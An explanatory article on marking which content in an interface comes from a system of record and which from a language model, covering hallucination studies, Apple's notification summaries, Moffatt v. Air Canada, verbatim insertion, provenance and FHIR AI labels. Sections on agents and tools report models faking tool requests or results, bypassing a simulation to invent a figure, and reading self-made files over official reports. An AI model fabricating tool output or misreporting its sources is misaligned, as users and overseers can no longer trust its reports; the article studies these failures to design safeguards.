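# Marking Which Content Comes from a Database and Which from a Language Model in the Same Interface

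## What goes wrong when record data and model text look alike?

Many screens now show values from a database alongside sentences written by a language model. A customer-support window shows the date an order shipped above a paragraph explaining the delay. A patient's chart lists laboratory results below a summary drafted by software. Search engines and office software do much the same. A screen or conversation that combines the two is a *mixed interface*, and its designers have to decide whether and how to show readers which content is which.

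*System of record* is the standard term for the database, such as a shop's order system, that an organisation treats as the authoritative source for a given piece of data. If an email gives one shipping date and the order system gives another, staff go by the order system. A *record value* is a value or passage that appears on the screen exactly as the system of record holds it. *Model text* is any wording that a language model produced, including wording that restates a record. Most problems arise because a date that a model has retyped looks the same as one that ordinary software fetched from the database.

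### How a correct record becomes a wrong sentence

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible *token* (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a text. Training on a very large amount of text sets those probabilities. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process doesn't include looking anything up. If a customer asks about an order and the model has no data on it, the model can still produce a date, because dates usually follow such words.

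*Retrieval* supplies the missing data. Before the model starts writing, ordinary software searches the database and pastes what it finds into the model's input, next to the customer's question. Suppose the input now contains "order 4471, dispatched 2 December". When the model reaches the words "left the warehouse on", the token "2" is then far more probable than "3" or "12", but not certain. The model generates the date in the same way as every other word, and a plain retrieval system doesn't check the finished sentence against the database field.

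Researchers call the resulting errors *hallucination*, meaning fluent text that the source does not support. The problem is older than chatbots. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2017 in which neural networks turned data records into smooth prose that didn't match them. It also cites an argument that current training and testing methods worsen the problem by rewarding a model for guessing when it should admit uncertainty.

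Language models sometimes add unsupported information even when the record in the input is correct. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, using a test close to the support-desk case. They converted facts about Czech and Slovak life into database-style entries (subject, relation, object) and had nine openly available models write up sets of one to nine entries in one or a few sentences, in four languages. Another model, whose ratings the team had compared with human ones, graded the results. It found unsupported information in 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the outputs from the two largest models, and in 3.6 to 12.8 percent of those from the three smallest. These figures exclude other mistakes, such as a missing fact or a wrong name. An English-only service would probably do better, because one of the four languages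 was Upper Sorbian, which has around 25,000 speakers and gave every model trouble.

Even at a rate of 0.6 percent, a company sending 10,000 such messages a day would send about 60 with an invented detail, and those would look like the others. The models also became less accurate as the number of facts in the input grew.

Some errors occur when the input contradicts what the model learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately falsified part of their data. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year, even though its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. Cases like this were rare, and the falsified entries scored on average only 0.05 points lower than the true ones on a five-point scale. Adding an instruction to treat the input as authoritative changed almost nothing.

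The clash is much stronger when the source makes a contested or sensitive claim. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents and asked 22 model versions to summarise them. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with what models treat as true in one document and conflicted with it in the other. Every version reported the conflicting claims less faithfully, by between 3.8 and 32.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but on safety topics it refused to summarise in 46.6 percent of cases, and a reader can see a refusal. The errors of one version of Tulu 3, an open research model, were harder to notice, because 46.9 percent of its summaries on safety topics stated the opposite of the source and gave no sign of the change.

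Shipping dates and account balances are very different from these claims, so the large gaps should not apply to them. A medical chart is a closer match. Zahraei and colleagues give the example of software that extracts data from clinical notes, which should keep the symptoms a patient reported even when they conflict with medical knowledge.

### Origin, truth and confidence

A sentence that faithfully reports a record can still be false, because records contain errors too. A warehouse worker may scan the wrong parcel, or a customer's old address may stay on file after they move. A system of record is authoritative because an organisation decided to rely on it, but that decision doesn't keep the entries accurate or current. Models offer little protection against these errors. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) confirmed in an experiment that models readily adopt false statements placed in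 their input. A model will usually repeat a wrong record and occasionally garble a correct one, and it will write both in the same style.

A reader may want to know where a sentence on the screen came from, whether it is true, and how much confidence the system assigns to it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A dispatch date can come straight from the record and still be false, and a remark with no source can be true. A model can assign a very high probability to a wrong digit, and a database field normally has no confidence figure. This makes marking harder than it sounds, because readers can easily take a badge that means "this came from our database" to mean "we have checked that this is correct".

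An invented example helps to keep these apart. A customer opens a support chat about a late parcel and sees four lines, all in the same type:

| Line on the screen | Kind | What it rests on | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Order 4471 left the warehouse on 2 December" | Copied | The dispatch date in the order record | The record is wrong, or a model garbled the date |
| "Your three open orders total $187.40" | Derived | Three amounts in the records: $42.15, $96.30 and $48.95 | The sum is off, or one order is no longer open |
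| "The delay is probably due to the storm" | Inferred | The dispatch date and a weather alert | Both facts hold, but the parcel is on the wrong truck |
| "Carriers usually refund after ten days" | Unsourced | The model's general knowledge | This carrier has a different rule, or none |

*Copied* content comes verbatim from a record. *Derived* content is a calculation from records or a summary of them. *Inferred* content is a conclusion someone could draw from the records but that no record contains. *Unsourced* content comes from what the model learned in training.

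The four lines need different kinds of checking. Anyone with access to the order system can quickly confirm the date and redo the sum, but no lookup will settle whether the storm caused the delay. The shop's systems hold nothing to compare the refund line with, yet it may harm the customer most, if they wait ten days for money that nobody promised. Real answers also mix different kinds of content in one sentence. In "Your order left on 2 December, so it should arrive by Friday", only a comma separates the copied fact from the inference.

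The customer's actions are what matter in the end. *Over-reliance* means following a system's output when it is wrong, as when the customer waits for the refund. The opposite mistake is rejecting output that is right, for instance by phoning the shop to question a correct dispatch date. *Appropriate reliance* means following output that is right and rejecting output that is wrong. A mark that makes people doubt everything on the screen is therefore no better than no mark, because they need to treat the date and the refund line differently.

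### False headlines under the BBC's name

The best-known public failure of this kind involved notification summaries, which Apple introduced on iPhones in late 2024 as part of its Apple Intelligence software. The feature condenses several alerts from an app into a line or two. The summary appeared in place of the alerts, under the app's own name and icon. For a news app, the publisher's original alert is the record and Apple's summary is the model text.

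In December 2024, one summary under the name of BBC News included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the other two items in the same notification, on Syria and South Korea, were accurate. All three appeared in a single line under the BBC's name, although the BBC had not written any of them in that form.

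Apple had marked the summaries with a simple icon, an arrow with two lines of text, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Daring Fireball's *Apple Claims It Will Soon ‘Further Clarify’ Which Notifications Are AI-Generated Summaries* argued that the icon's meaning was far from obvious and that most users did not know to look for it. It concluded that even someone who had knowingly switched on a test feature could reasonably mistake the Mangione line for the BBC's own reporting. This is one technology writer's judgement and is not based on a survey. The same writer found the summaries very useful and the error rate very low, and wanted Apple to keep the feature but mark the summaries more clearly and make fewer mistakes.

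The BBC complained in December and Apple replied in January 2025. In the meantime, hours before the match began, another summary stated that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025) reproduced Apple's reply, in which the company promised an update to "further clarify when the text being displayed is summarization". Critics thought this was not enough. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported that later that month Apple switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps and began italicizing those from all other apps. The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted them kept off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline.

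Apple and the press group were partly arguing about different things, since Apple had promised to show where the text came from, while the press group was concerned with its accuracy. With a clear label, BBC readers would have known whom to blame for the Mangione headline, but it would still have been false.

Italics remained the only mark on summaries outside news, including those of prices and order confirmations. Apple's *Use notifications on your iPhone or iPad* explains the italics and adds that tapping a summary opens the full text. In March 2025, the One Foot Tsunami blog post *Notification Summary Miscues* collected a few days' worth of errors in email summaries. An order for $4.27 had become a $427 order, an example of how the copied line on the support screen can go wrong. A receipt for two e-bike rides, at $1.28 and $1.17, came to $2.45. The summary treated that total as a third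 ride and gave a new total of $5.89, which isn't even the sum of the three numbers. The blogger noticed the errors because the amounts were absurd, but an order for $42.70 that turned into $47.20 would be much harder to spot.

News summaries returned to iPhones with iOS 26 in autumn 2025. In a test version quoted by 9to5Mac, a red warning at set-up read "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary also carried a permanent line, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", in addition to the italics. Other categories of app did not get the line, according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*. The stronger label went to the apps whose publishers had complained, so a garbled summary of a bill would still have been marked only by italics.

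It is hard to say whether the summaries have become more accurate. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could recall none since the return, which is encouraging but rests on one person's memory. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested the summarising model itself on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. In 15 percent of them, the model invented an association that was not in the text, compared with 6 percent for a Google model a third of its size. Ambiguous texts make this mistake more likely, so the figure does not estimate the error rate for everyday alerts, but it does show that the model still fills gaps with invented details. Apple's user guide for iOS 27 still includes notification summaries and lets owners choose which apps they cover, but its instructions do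 not explain how to recognise a summary.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer had lost several hundred dollars by relying on a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights at full price, applied for the reduction within a week, and spent months trying to get the money. An Air Canada representative eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed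 to the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that the correct policy was available elsewhere on its site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the liability argument "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the website. Rivers also said the airline had not explained why the policy page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

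Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or a set of scripted replies. Either way, Moffatt saw an answer that looked like the airline's policy but contradicted it, and both carried the airline's name. The link worked like an inline citation, with the correct rule one click away, but Rivers still held that relying on the answer was reasonable because customers had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate. The decision does not settle whether a written warning or a contract term would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never submitted the relevant text, and Rivers held that it had not proven a contractual defence.

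## How can software guarantee that a displayed value came from the record?

Apple's summaries could turn a $4.27 order into a $427 order because a language model rewrote the whole message, including the price. Software can prevent this kind of error by never letting the model write the price. In *verbatim insertion*, the model writes a sentence with a gap and names the database field that belongs there, and ordinary software copies the value from the system of record into the gap. This guarantees that the characters on the screen match a stored value, but the model still picks the field and writes the rest of the sentence.

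### Leaving gaps for software to fill

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called *symbolically grounded generation*, or SymGen. The data pairs each field name with a stored value. An ordinary model answer is a sequence of words from a vocabulary *V*. A SymGen answer can also include field names from the set *F*, so it belongs to `(V ∪ F)*`, where the star means a sequence of any length. A parser, which is a small conventional program, then replaces each field name with its stored value.

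In the order example from the previous section, the software gives the model the customer's question and the records, with every field named. It also tells the model to refer to fields by name. The model might then write:

```
Order {{ order.id }} left the warehouse on {{ order.dispatched }}.
Your three open orders total
${{ open[0].amount + open[1].amount + open[2].amount }}.
```

The double braces come from Jinja, a common tool for filling in web pages. The parser looks up the order number and the dispatch date, adds $42.15, $96.30 and $48.95, and inserts the results. The customer reads that order 4471 left the warehouse on 2 December and that the three open orders total $187.40.

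The model cannot turn 2 December into 12 December here, because it doesn't write any of the digits. If it names a field that doesn't exist, SymGen's parser prints "undefined" in the gap, so a customer would read "left the warehouse on undefined" and wouldn't plan around a wrong date. If the notation is broken, the parser withholds the whole answer. In the tests on biographies and basketball reports, at most 4 percent of outputs contained such an error.

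The total needs more care because it is derived content. The parser does the arithmetic, so the addition will be right, but the model wrote the formula, which can be wrong. For example, a formula that leaves out the third order gives an incorrect total of $138.45. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show a case in which the model added 1 to stored values for no good reason.

Writing with references also made some answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94 percent of the time in ordinary prose and 66 percent with references. GPT-4 dropped from 94 to 88 percent. Biographies were about as good either way, while basketball reports written with references were usually slightly less similar to the human-written ones.

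### What SymGen's tests found

Verbatim insertion doesn't stop a model from naming the wrong field, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues measured how often that happened. They used the statistics of 20 basketball games, from a collection that averages 644 fields per game. Three of them judged whether each reference pointed to the field the sentence was about. They found that 99.77 percent of the references were correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.52 percent with GPT-4.

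For comparison, the team tried a simple text search that linked every occurrence of a stored value in the text to that value's field. Only 35.40 percent of its links were correct on the GPT-3.5 texts and 46.10 percent on the GPT-4 texts. A table of basketball statistics contains many sevens, so finding a 7 in a sentence isn't enough to identify whose rebounds it counts.

The team also tested whether the references help people check a text. Sixty paid annotators each compared four game summaries with the statistics and decided whether there was an error. In two of the four, they could hover over a number to see which field it came from. To plant an error, the team swapped one reference for another whose value was within 2 units of the original. A practice question, for example, credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point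 shooting percentage.

Annotators took an average of 1.98 minutes per summary with the hover text and 2.50 minutes without it, a reduction of about 20 percent. They did not find errors more often with the hover text, but they felt slightly more confident in their answers (4.63 versus 4.44 on a five-point scale).

The time saved would matter to someone whose job is to check every number. The accuracy result is more discouraging because the conditions were favourable. The planted errors were the kind that hover text exposes, and the annotators knew they were looking for errors and earned a bonus for right answers. A customer glancing at an order page is unlikely to do better.

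The accuracy figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and current models probably make fewer reference errors. The user study is less outdated because better models would not change how people use hover text.

### Quoting whole passages

Many records are documents, and a reader of a medical guideline may need its exact wording. In 2024, engineers at Invetech, a medical device design company, described a method for displaying exact wording, which they called *deterministic quoting*. Their interface shows quotations on a blue background, and none of the quoted text has passed through a language model.

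The software splits the source documents into paragraph-sized pieces and gives each a unique reference string, such as a document title and section number. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the relevant pieces and passes them to the model with their reference strings. The model writes an answer that includes quotations, each with its reference string. The software then discards the quoted words, since the model may have altered them, and uses the string to look up and insert the original passage. If the model has invented a reference string, the lookup finds nothing and the software rejects the quotation.

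Invetech compared this with a standard retrieval system on 60 examples from a private dataset. The text in the blue boxes contained no invented content, as the design requires. Outside the boxes, the hallucination rate fell from 12 percent to 2 percent, or from about seven cases to one. This is encouraging, but the test was very small and run by the method's own developers. The quoted material was relevant in 92 percent of cases, so in about five cases the reader saw an authentic but irrelevant passage.

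In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) applied a similar idea to clinicians' questions about hospital notes. Their system first selects relevant sentences from the notes. A model then drafts a template to suit the question, and software inserts the selected sentences, numbered and word for word. The competition they had entered limited answers to 75 words. The filled templates were often longer, so a model had to shorten them, and some answers lost their exact wording.

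The system was also weak at selecting which sentences to cite. Human annotators considered 48.1 percent of its cited sentences essential, and it found 56.8 percent of all the essential ones. One published answer opens with "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and then lists three genuine sentences from the notes. The model's introduction makes the last one misleading, because that sentence reports that the patient's wound was healing well, which can't be a reason for an operation that had already taken place.

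*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) examines when exact wording is worth having. Some clinical questions require interpretation because the answer is spread over several sections or depends on the patient. For others, such as questions about a drug dose or the rule for calling intensive care, a small change of wording can harm someone. The paper's preferred method suits this second group. The software numbers every line of the clinical guideline, the model outputs only line numbers, and the software rebuilds the answer from those lines.

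Three clinicians from the research team rated the answers to 96 questions about acute care and judged 95.8 percent of them relevant. They rated the amount of information "just right" in 62.5 percent of the answers. Another 29 percent included unnecessary material, 8 percent had minor omissions, and none had major ones.

Ive and colleagues also asked models to copy out the relevant sentences instead of giving their line numbers. With one open model, the line-number answers contained 94 percent of the words in the reference answers, compared with 83 percent for the copied answers, but were more than twice as long. This doesn't show that line numbers find more of the relevant text, because the line-number prompt told the model to select as many relevant lines as possible, including doubtful ones, while the copying prompt asked for the minimum. The clear advantage of line numbers is that the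 model can't change the wording.

Exact quotation can also produce long answers. On national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, GPT-5 mini's line selections averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. A doctor looking for one dose may well prefer a summary to a quotation that long.

### Asking the model for its source, or searching for one afterwards

Many systems instead let the model write freely and attach a source to the result. A developer can either ask the model which passages it used or use *post-hoc matching*, in which software searches the documents for a passage that resembles the finished answer.

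Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested both approaches in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*. They used 500 question-document pairs from each of five collections, which included scientific papers, legal contracts and medical texts. A model answered each question from the full document and then listed the sentences that its answer came from. The researchers asked the same model the same question but showed it only the listed sentences. If the new answer was equivalent to the old one, they counted the source as *verifiable*.

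The listed sentences passed this test in 65 percent of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74 percent for GPT-4o and 53 percent for Gemini 2 Flash. The paper describes roughly half as unverifiable, but by its own figures 26 to 47 percent failed. All three models are old, so current ones may well have lower failure rates.

Post-hoc matching did no better. It ranked sentences by *embedding similarity*, a numerical measure of how close two texts are in meaning. When the software returned the best-matching 10 percent of a document, GPT-4o could reproduce its answer in 49 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the collection. When the software returned 1 percent, which a person could read quickly, GPT-4o could do so in 9 to 23 percent of cases.

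The team's tool, BLIP, removes sentences from the document and asks the question again, repeating this until it can't remove another without changing the answer. The remaining sentences always give the same answer, because the tool checks them before returning them. The search takes about as much computation as answering the original question, or somewhat more. In two collections of questions about tables, where the researchers knew which rows held the answer, BLIP found exactly those rows for at least 96 percent of questions. The models found them for 58 to 83 percent when asked directly.

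"Verifiable" here means only that the excerpt leads the same model to the same answer. If the model misreads the full document, it may misread the excerpt in the same way. Lin and colleagues point out that for the average of the numbers 1 to 5, the tool could return just the number 3, since its average is also 3. In another of their examples, which asks when a paper was published, one excerpt gives the right year but comes from the reference list and describes a different paper, and only a person can tell that it doesn't support the answer.

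Checking numbers after the model has written them is simpler but misses some errors. The system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026), which runs experiments and writes them up, compares every number in its results tables with a list of measured values and accepts differences of up to 1 percent to allow for rounding. The same tolerance on the order page would accept any total between $185.53 and $189.27. The check also does not cover the prose, where the system may describe a method or dataset it never used. Some hospital software likewise matches each sentence of a summary to the patient's notes after a model has written it.

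All of these methods reconstruct a value's origin after the fact. With verbatim insertion, the software fetches the value itself, so it can log the source instead of reconstructing it.

### How an authentic value can still mislead

An order record may hold the date the customer placed the order, the date it left the warehouse and the date it should arrive. If the model writes the field name for the order date after the words "left the warehouse on", the parser inserts a real date from the right order, but the sentence is false. The parser cannot detect the error because the field exists and the value matches the record. SymGen's models made this error in fewer than one in 200 references. A provenance mark on the date may make the error more convincing than an ordinary mistake.

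The choice of what to report can also mislead. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write reports from finished statistical results. In one design, the model chose the findings and numbers, and software inserted them into fixed sentences. When the researchers repeated this process on the same brain-scan results, the reports had only 61.1 percent of their numbers in common. Two readers could therefore see quite different findings, all presented as coming from the same record.

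A displayed value can match the record exactly and still mislead readers. In the brain-scan data, 10,041 brain connections differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only 8 remained after the analysis accounted for each person's body mass index. Almost all of the difference therefore followed body mass index itself rather than obesity as a separate category. A template that displayed only the 10,041 would leave readers with the wrong idea.

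The words around a value can reverse its meaning. Fan and colleagues had a reviewer check 120 summaries of clinical trials for each method. Of the 119 template-based summaries that stated a clear direction, 17 had it backwards, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. So did 14 of 117 freely written summaries, so the template did not reduce this error. On an order page, "we have refunded $42.15" could contain a correctly copied amount but describe a refund that never happened.

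The template design also produced invented results in about 2.5 percent of outputs, compared with 5.9 percent for free writing. Its model supplied the numbers for the slots, whereas SymGen's model supplies only field names. Developers who want the guarantee need to ensure that software fetches the value, because a filled template looks the same whether the value came from software or the model.

In Fan and colleagues' method, software fixes the claims a report may make, the numbers, the direction of each effect and how strongly the text may state it before the model writes anything. The model adds only connecting sentences. With this method, repeated brain-scan reports shared 98.5 percent of their numbers, and none of the trial summaries reversed a finding, although 4 of 120 left the direction unclear. Developers have to define the permitted claims and their risks for each subject in advance.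 A shop could do this for dispatch dates and refunds, but hardly for every question a customer might ask.

Derived content is also a problem when an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, creates its own intermediate files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studied agents that ran simulations and answered questions about the results. When the agents had to open the simulation tool's official report themselves, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 skipped it in more than half of their runs and mostly read files of results they had defined themselves. Anthropic's Sonnet skipped the report in about one run in ten. If an interface copied a number exactly from one of these agent-defined files, the number still wouldn't come from the system of record. The guarantee therefore has to cover the file's origin as well as the copying.

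A model can also bypass the protected route. In *Grid-Mind* (2026), an assistant for electricity planners took its figures from simulation software, so the model could not alter them. But when asked how much capacity one point in the network could take, DeepSeek-R1 skipped the simulation and answered "approximately 127 MW", more than thirty times the verified limit of 3.9 MW. Every simulated figure in such a system can be authentic while a figure the model wrote itself is wrong, so readers need to be able to tell the two apart.

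### Why the application has to draw the mark

If an interface gives a blue background to any text between two quotation tags, and the model writes those tags, the interface can present a sentence the model invented as a quotation. Deterministic quoting avoids this by replacing whatever the model wrote between the tags with text retrieved from the database. The blue background then shows that the lookup succeeded, which only the application can check.

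*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) shows how readily a model can fake a lookup. The paper tests an assistant that helps engineers choose settings for metal 3D printing. The assistant runs on Claude Opus 4.5, which sends requests to prediction software and reports the results. With the software connected, the model accurately reported the values that were checked. When the researchers disconnected the software and repeated the 725 test runs with the same instructions, the model made up either a request to the software or its results in 80 percent of them.

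They also tested a filter in the application that the model could not influence. When no tool had returned a usable result, the filter blocked any answer containing text formatted as a tool request or result. It caught every invented request and blocked none of the 29 answers that had legitimately used no tool. It was less effective against unsupported predictions in ordinary prose, which lack that formatting. An application can easily refuse to mark a number from such a prediction as a record value, but it may not be able to detect that the number is made up.

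Solatorio (2025), at the World Bank, designed a protocol called *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, in which the model writes a number together with the identifier of a database entry. The *renderer*, the software that draws the screen, compares the number with the entry and adds a badge if they match. Readers should treat any number without a badge as unverified. Solatorio proves that a model can't trigger the badge by writing a tick, the word "verified" or web-page code, because the renderer ignores these when deciding whether to add it.

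That proof covers the renderer's decision, but readers see only the screen, where a tick typed by the model could still look like the real badge. The application therefore has to strip out lookalikes or use a design that model text can't reproduce, such as a background colour.

With PCN, unlike verbatim insertion, the model writes the number itself, so whether the number gets the badge depends on what counts as a match. In Solatorio's example, the official figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 is 5.7 percent. The paper first presents "6%" as a model error, but later shows it receiving the badge under a rule that allows rounding to whole numbers. As defined, that rule would also accept 6.4 percent, since 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. For a drug dose, Solatorio suggests requiring an exact match.

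A model that fails to attach identifiers will leave many correct numbers without a badge, and Solatorio warns that the system may then seem unreliable. Users may also mistake the badge for a sign that the whole statement is true.

To draw a mark in the right place, the application also needs the start and end positions of each inserted value. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a simple method in which the software records its position in the text just before and just after it writes each value, so it never has to search for the value later. The method also works when German grammar changes a value, such as the surname Fehling becoming Fehlings, because a fixed rule in the software adds the ending and the recorded span covers exactly what the software wrote.

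On the order page, the application could use such positions to colour "2 December" and leave the words around it plain. But the positions apply only to that piece of text, and if someone copies the sentence into an email, the mark disappears unless the label is stored with the data.

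## How does a mark survive when text is saved, copied or passed on?

Text leaves the screen where it was marked when staff paste it into an email, save it in a customer's file or let another program read it. The riskiest of these is *write-back*, in which software or a person saves model text into the system of record. Later screens then fetch the text as a record value, and any model given the record as input will treat it as one too.

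### How a guess becomes a record

Suppose the chat about order 4471 has ended, and the shop's software prompts the model to write a short note about it. The model condenses its inference that the delay was "probably due to the storm" and its unsourced remark about refunds into "Delayed by storm. Refund possible after ten days." The software saves this in the order's notes field.

Two days later the customer phones. The employee's screen shows the note beside the dispatch date. Ordinary software inserted both verbatim from the database, so both have the background colour that marks a record value. A second model then drafts a reply: "Our records show that a storm delayed your parcel. You can claim a refund after ten days."

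The inference is now copied content, without the word "probably". Nobody at the shop wrote the refund rule, but it now has a database field as its source. Inserting the field's text verbatim can't reveal this problem, just as it can't reveal that the wrong field was chosen. The note may be fair evidence of what the chatbot told the customer, but it isn't evidence of what delayed the parcel or when the carrier pays. The database has to store the note's origin next to the note to keep what the chatbot said separate from what is known about the parcel and the carrier.

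### Where-provenance

Database researchers studied how to track the origins of data long before chatbots. *Why and Where* (2001), by Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan, distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query result. *Why-provenance* is the stored data that explain why the result appears. *Where-provenance* is the exact place in the database that a value came from.

In a table, that place is a cell, whose address consists of the table, the row and the column. The dispatch date on the order screen comes from `(orders, 4471, dispatched)`, and software can copy this address whenever it copies the date. The software calculated the total of $187.40 from three order rows, so no cell holds it and it has no where-provenance. A system that tracks only copying would therefore show the total without a source. For derived content, it also has to store the calculation and the addresses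 of the inputs.

Where-provenance also distinguishes copying from retyping. A query can print the order number stored in a row, or it can find the same row and print "4471" because the programmer typed that number into the query. Both look the same on screen, but only the first number came from a cell. A date that a language model has retyped is like the second number because it wasn't copied from a cell either.

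In the write-back example, the note on the employee's screen has the address `(orders, 4471, notes)`. That address correctly identifies the cell the note came from, but not the model that filled the cell. The cell needs its own label, and the software needs a rule for what happens to that label when it combines values. A cautious rule is to label any result with at least one AI-written input. This never hides a model's involvement, but after many rounds of write-back, so much of the database could carry the label that it would no longer help anyone decide what to check.

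### The AI label in health records

Hospitals face the same problem with higher stakes. Many exchange data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a format maintained by the standards body HL7 International. FHIR divides a patient's chart into *resources*, such as a laboratory result or a care plan. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to labelling resources that AI has produced or changed.

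The basic label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It means that AI produced or changed at least part of the resource. The code sits in the `meta.security` field, which is in the same place in every resource, so software can find it without knowing the resource's type. A second, inline label can mark the specific element that AI produced or changed.

In the invented fragment below, a laboratory measured the potassium level and a model wrote the comment. The fragment omits or shortens the web addresses that define each code in real files.

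```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "meta": {
    "security": [
      { "code": "AIAST" },
      { "code": "PROCESSINLINE" }
    ]
  },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 5.9, "unit": "mmol/L" },
  "note": [{
    "extension": [{
      "url": "inline-sec-label",
      "valueCoding": { "code": "AIAST" }
    }],
    "text": "High potassium, possibly due to the new tablets."
  }]
}
```

The first AIAST applies to the whole resource. `PROCESSINLINE` signals that the receiving software should look for labels further down, and the second AIAST marks the comment. An interface could use these labels to colour the comment and leave the 5.9 plain.

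Further detail goes into a *Provenance* record, a separate resource that points to the one it describes. It can name the AI system and its version, the instructions and patient data the system received, the time, and any person who checked the result. The guide makes only the basic label compulsory:

| Part | What it shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AIAST on the resource | AI produced or changed some of it | Mandatory |
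| AIAST on an element | Which part AI produced or changed | Optional |
| Provenance record | Which system, which inputs, when, who checked | Optional |
| Model description and stored prompt | Details of the system and its instructions | Optional |

The basic label was also optional in earlier drafts. In one of them, HL7 explained that labels might have adverse effects in some uses. The argument for making the label compulsory was that software would otherwise have to search for a Provenance record every time it read a resource. HL7's change log now lists the label as "required always".

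One purpose of the guide is to let a hospital find all the data that a faulty model affected, but the mandatory label, AIAST, doesn't name the model. A hospital that stores only this label can find all the data that AI affected, but can't tell which of it the faulty model affected.

AIAST also doesn't separate copied content from inferred content. The earlier draft describes an AI system that converts a PDF of a blood test into FHIR data. All the resulting resources get the AIAST label, even if every number matches the PDF, and a model's speculative diagnosis would get the same label. The inline label shows where AI was involved, but not whether it transcribed the value or made it up.

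The guide also relies on the sending system to declare its use of AI. HL7 places detection outside the guide's scope, so a missing label is informative only if the reader knows the sender follows the rules.

### Where the health standard stands

At the end of 2026 the guide was a trial-use standard that still appeared to be awaiting official release. HL7's January 2026 ballot version carried a notice that no official version existed yet. The current text is numbered 1.0.0 but is a working build, marked "not an authorized publication". According to HL7, it relies on a software package dated 28 October 2026, so it can't be much older than that.

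Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) describes a small German project that comes closest to a record system that shows the labels to its users. Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at cognovis, had the guide working in two medical practices with about ten doctors. Software turns speech into text and disguises the patient's identity, then a language model suggests entries for the chart. Once a doctor approves the entries, the system saves them with a Provenance record.

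In August 2026 the system wrote these records but not yet the AIAST label. Sussdorff was building an "AI assisted" tag that would appear next to each affected field and open the Provenance record when clicked. That tag may be in use by now, but only about ten doctors would see it. The amount of work doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since Sussdorff put it at about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation.

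A stored label isn't always shown to readers. Joseph (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Labels in Drupal*, tested an AI-labelling add-on for Drupal, a program for running websites. In one page layout, the label remained in the page's data but didn't appear on the screen.

### What a label should show after a person approves the text

If the employee reads the storm note and clicks "approve", a model still wrote it, and replacing the label "AI-generated" with "reviewed" loses that fact. Under the FHIR guide, AIAST stays on the resource because the rule covers any AI influence, and the Provenance record lists the reviewer separately. HL7 did this for a September 2025 list of codes in its own guide, where the record lists GitHub Copilot AI as author and John F. Moehrke, one of the guide's contributors, as verifier.

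Other schemes put both facts on one scale. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a member of the HL7 project, divided data into "AI-authored", "AI-recommended" (a person approved an AI suggestion) and "AI-assisted" (a person was the main author). The HL7 group later removed its experimental codes for this kind of context. *AI Content Disclosure for HTML*, a draft from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, proposes an attribute that website authors could add to any part of a page. One of its values, `ai-assisted`, also marks the content as reviewed by a person. W3C (2026) scheduled a vote on the final draft for 5 October, but approval alone would not make the attribute part of HTML.

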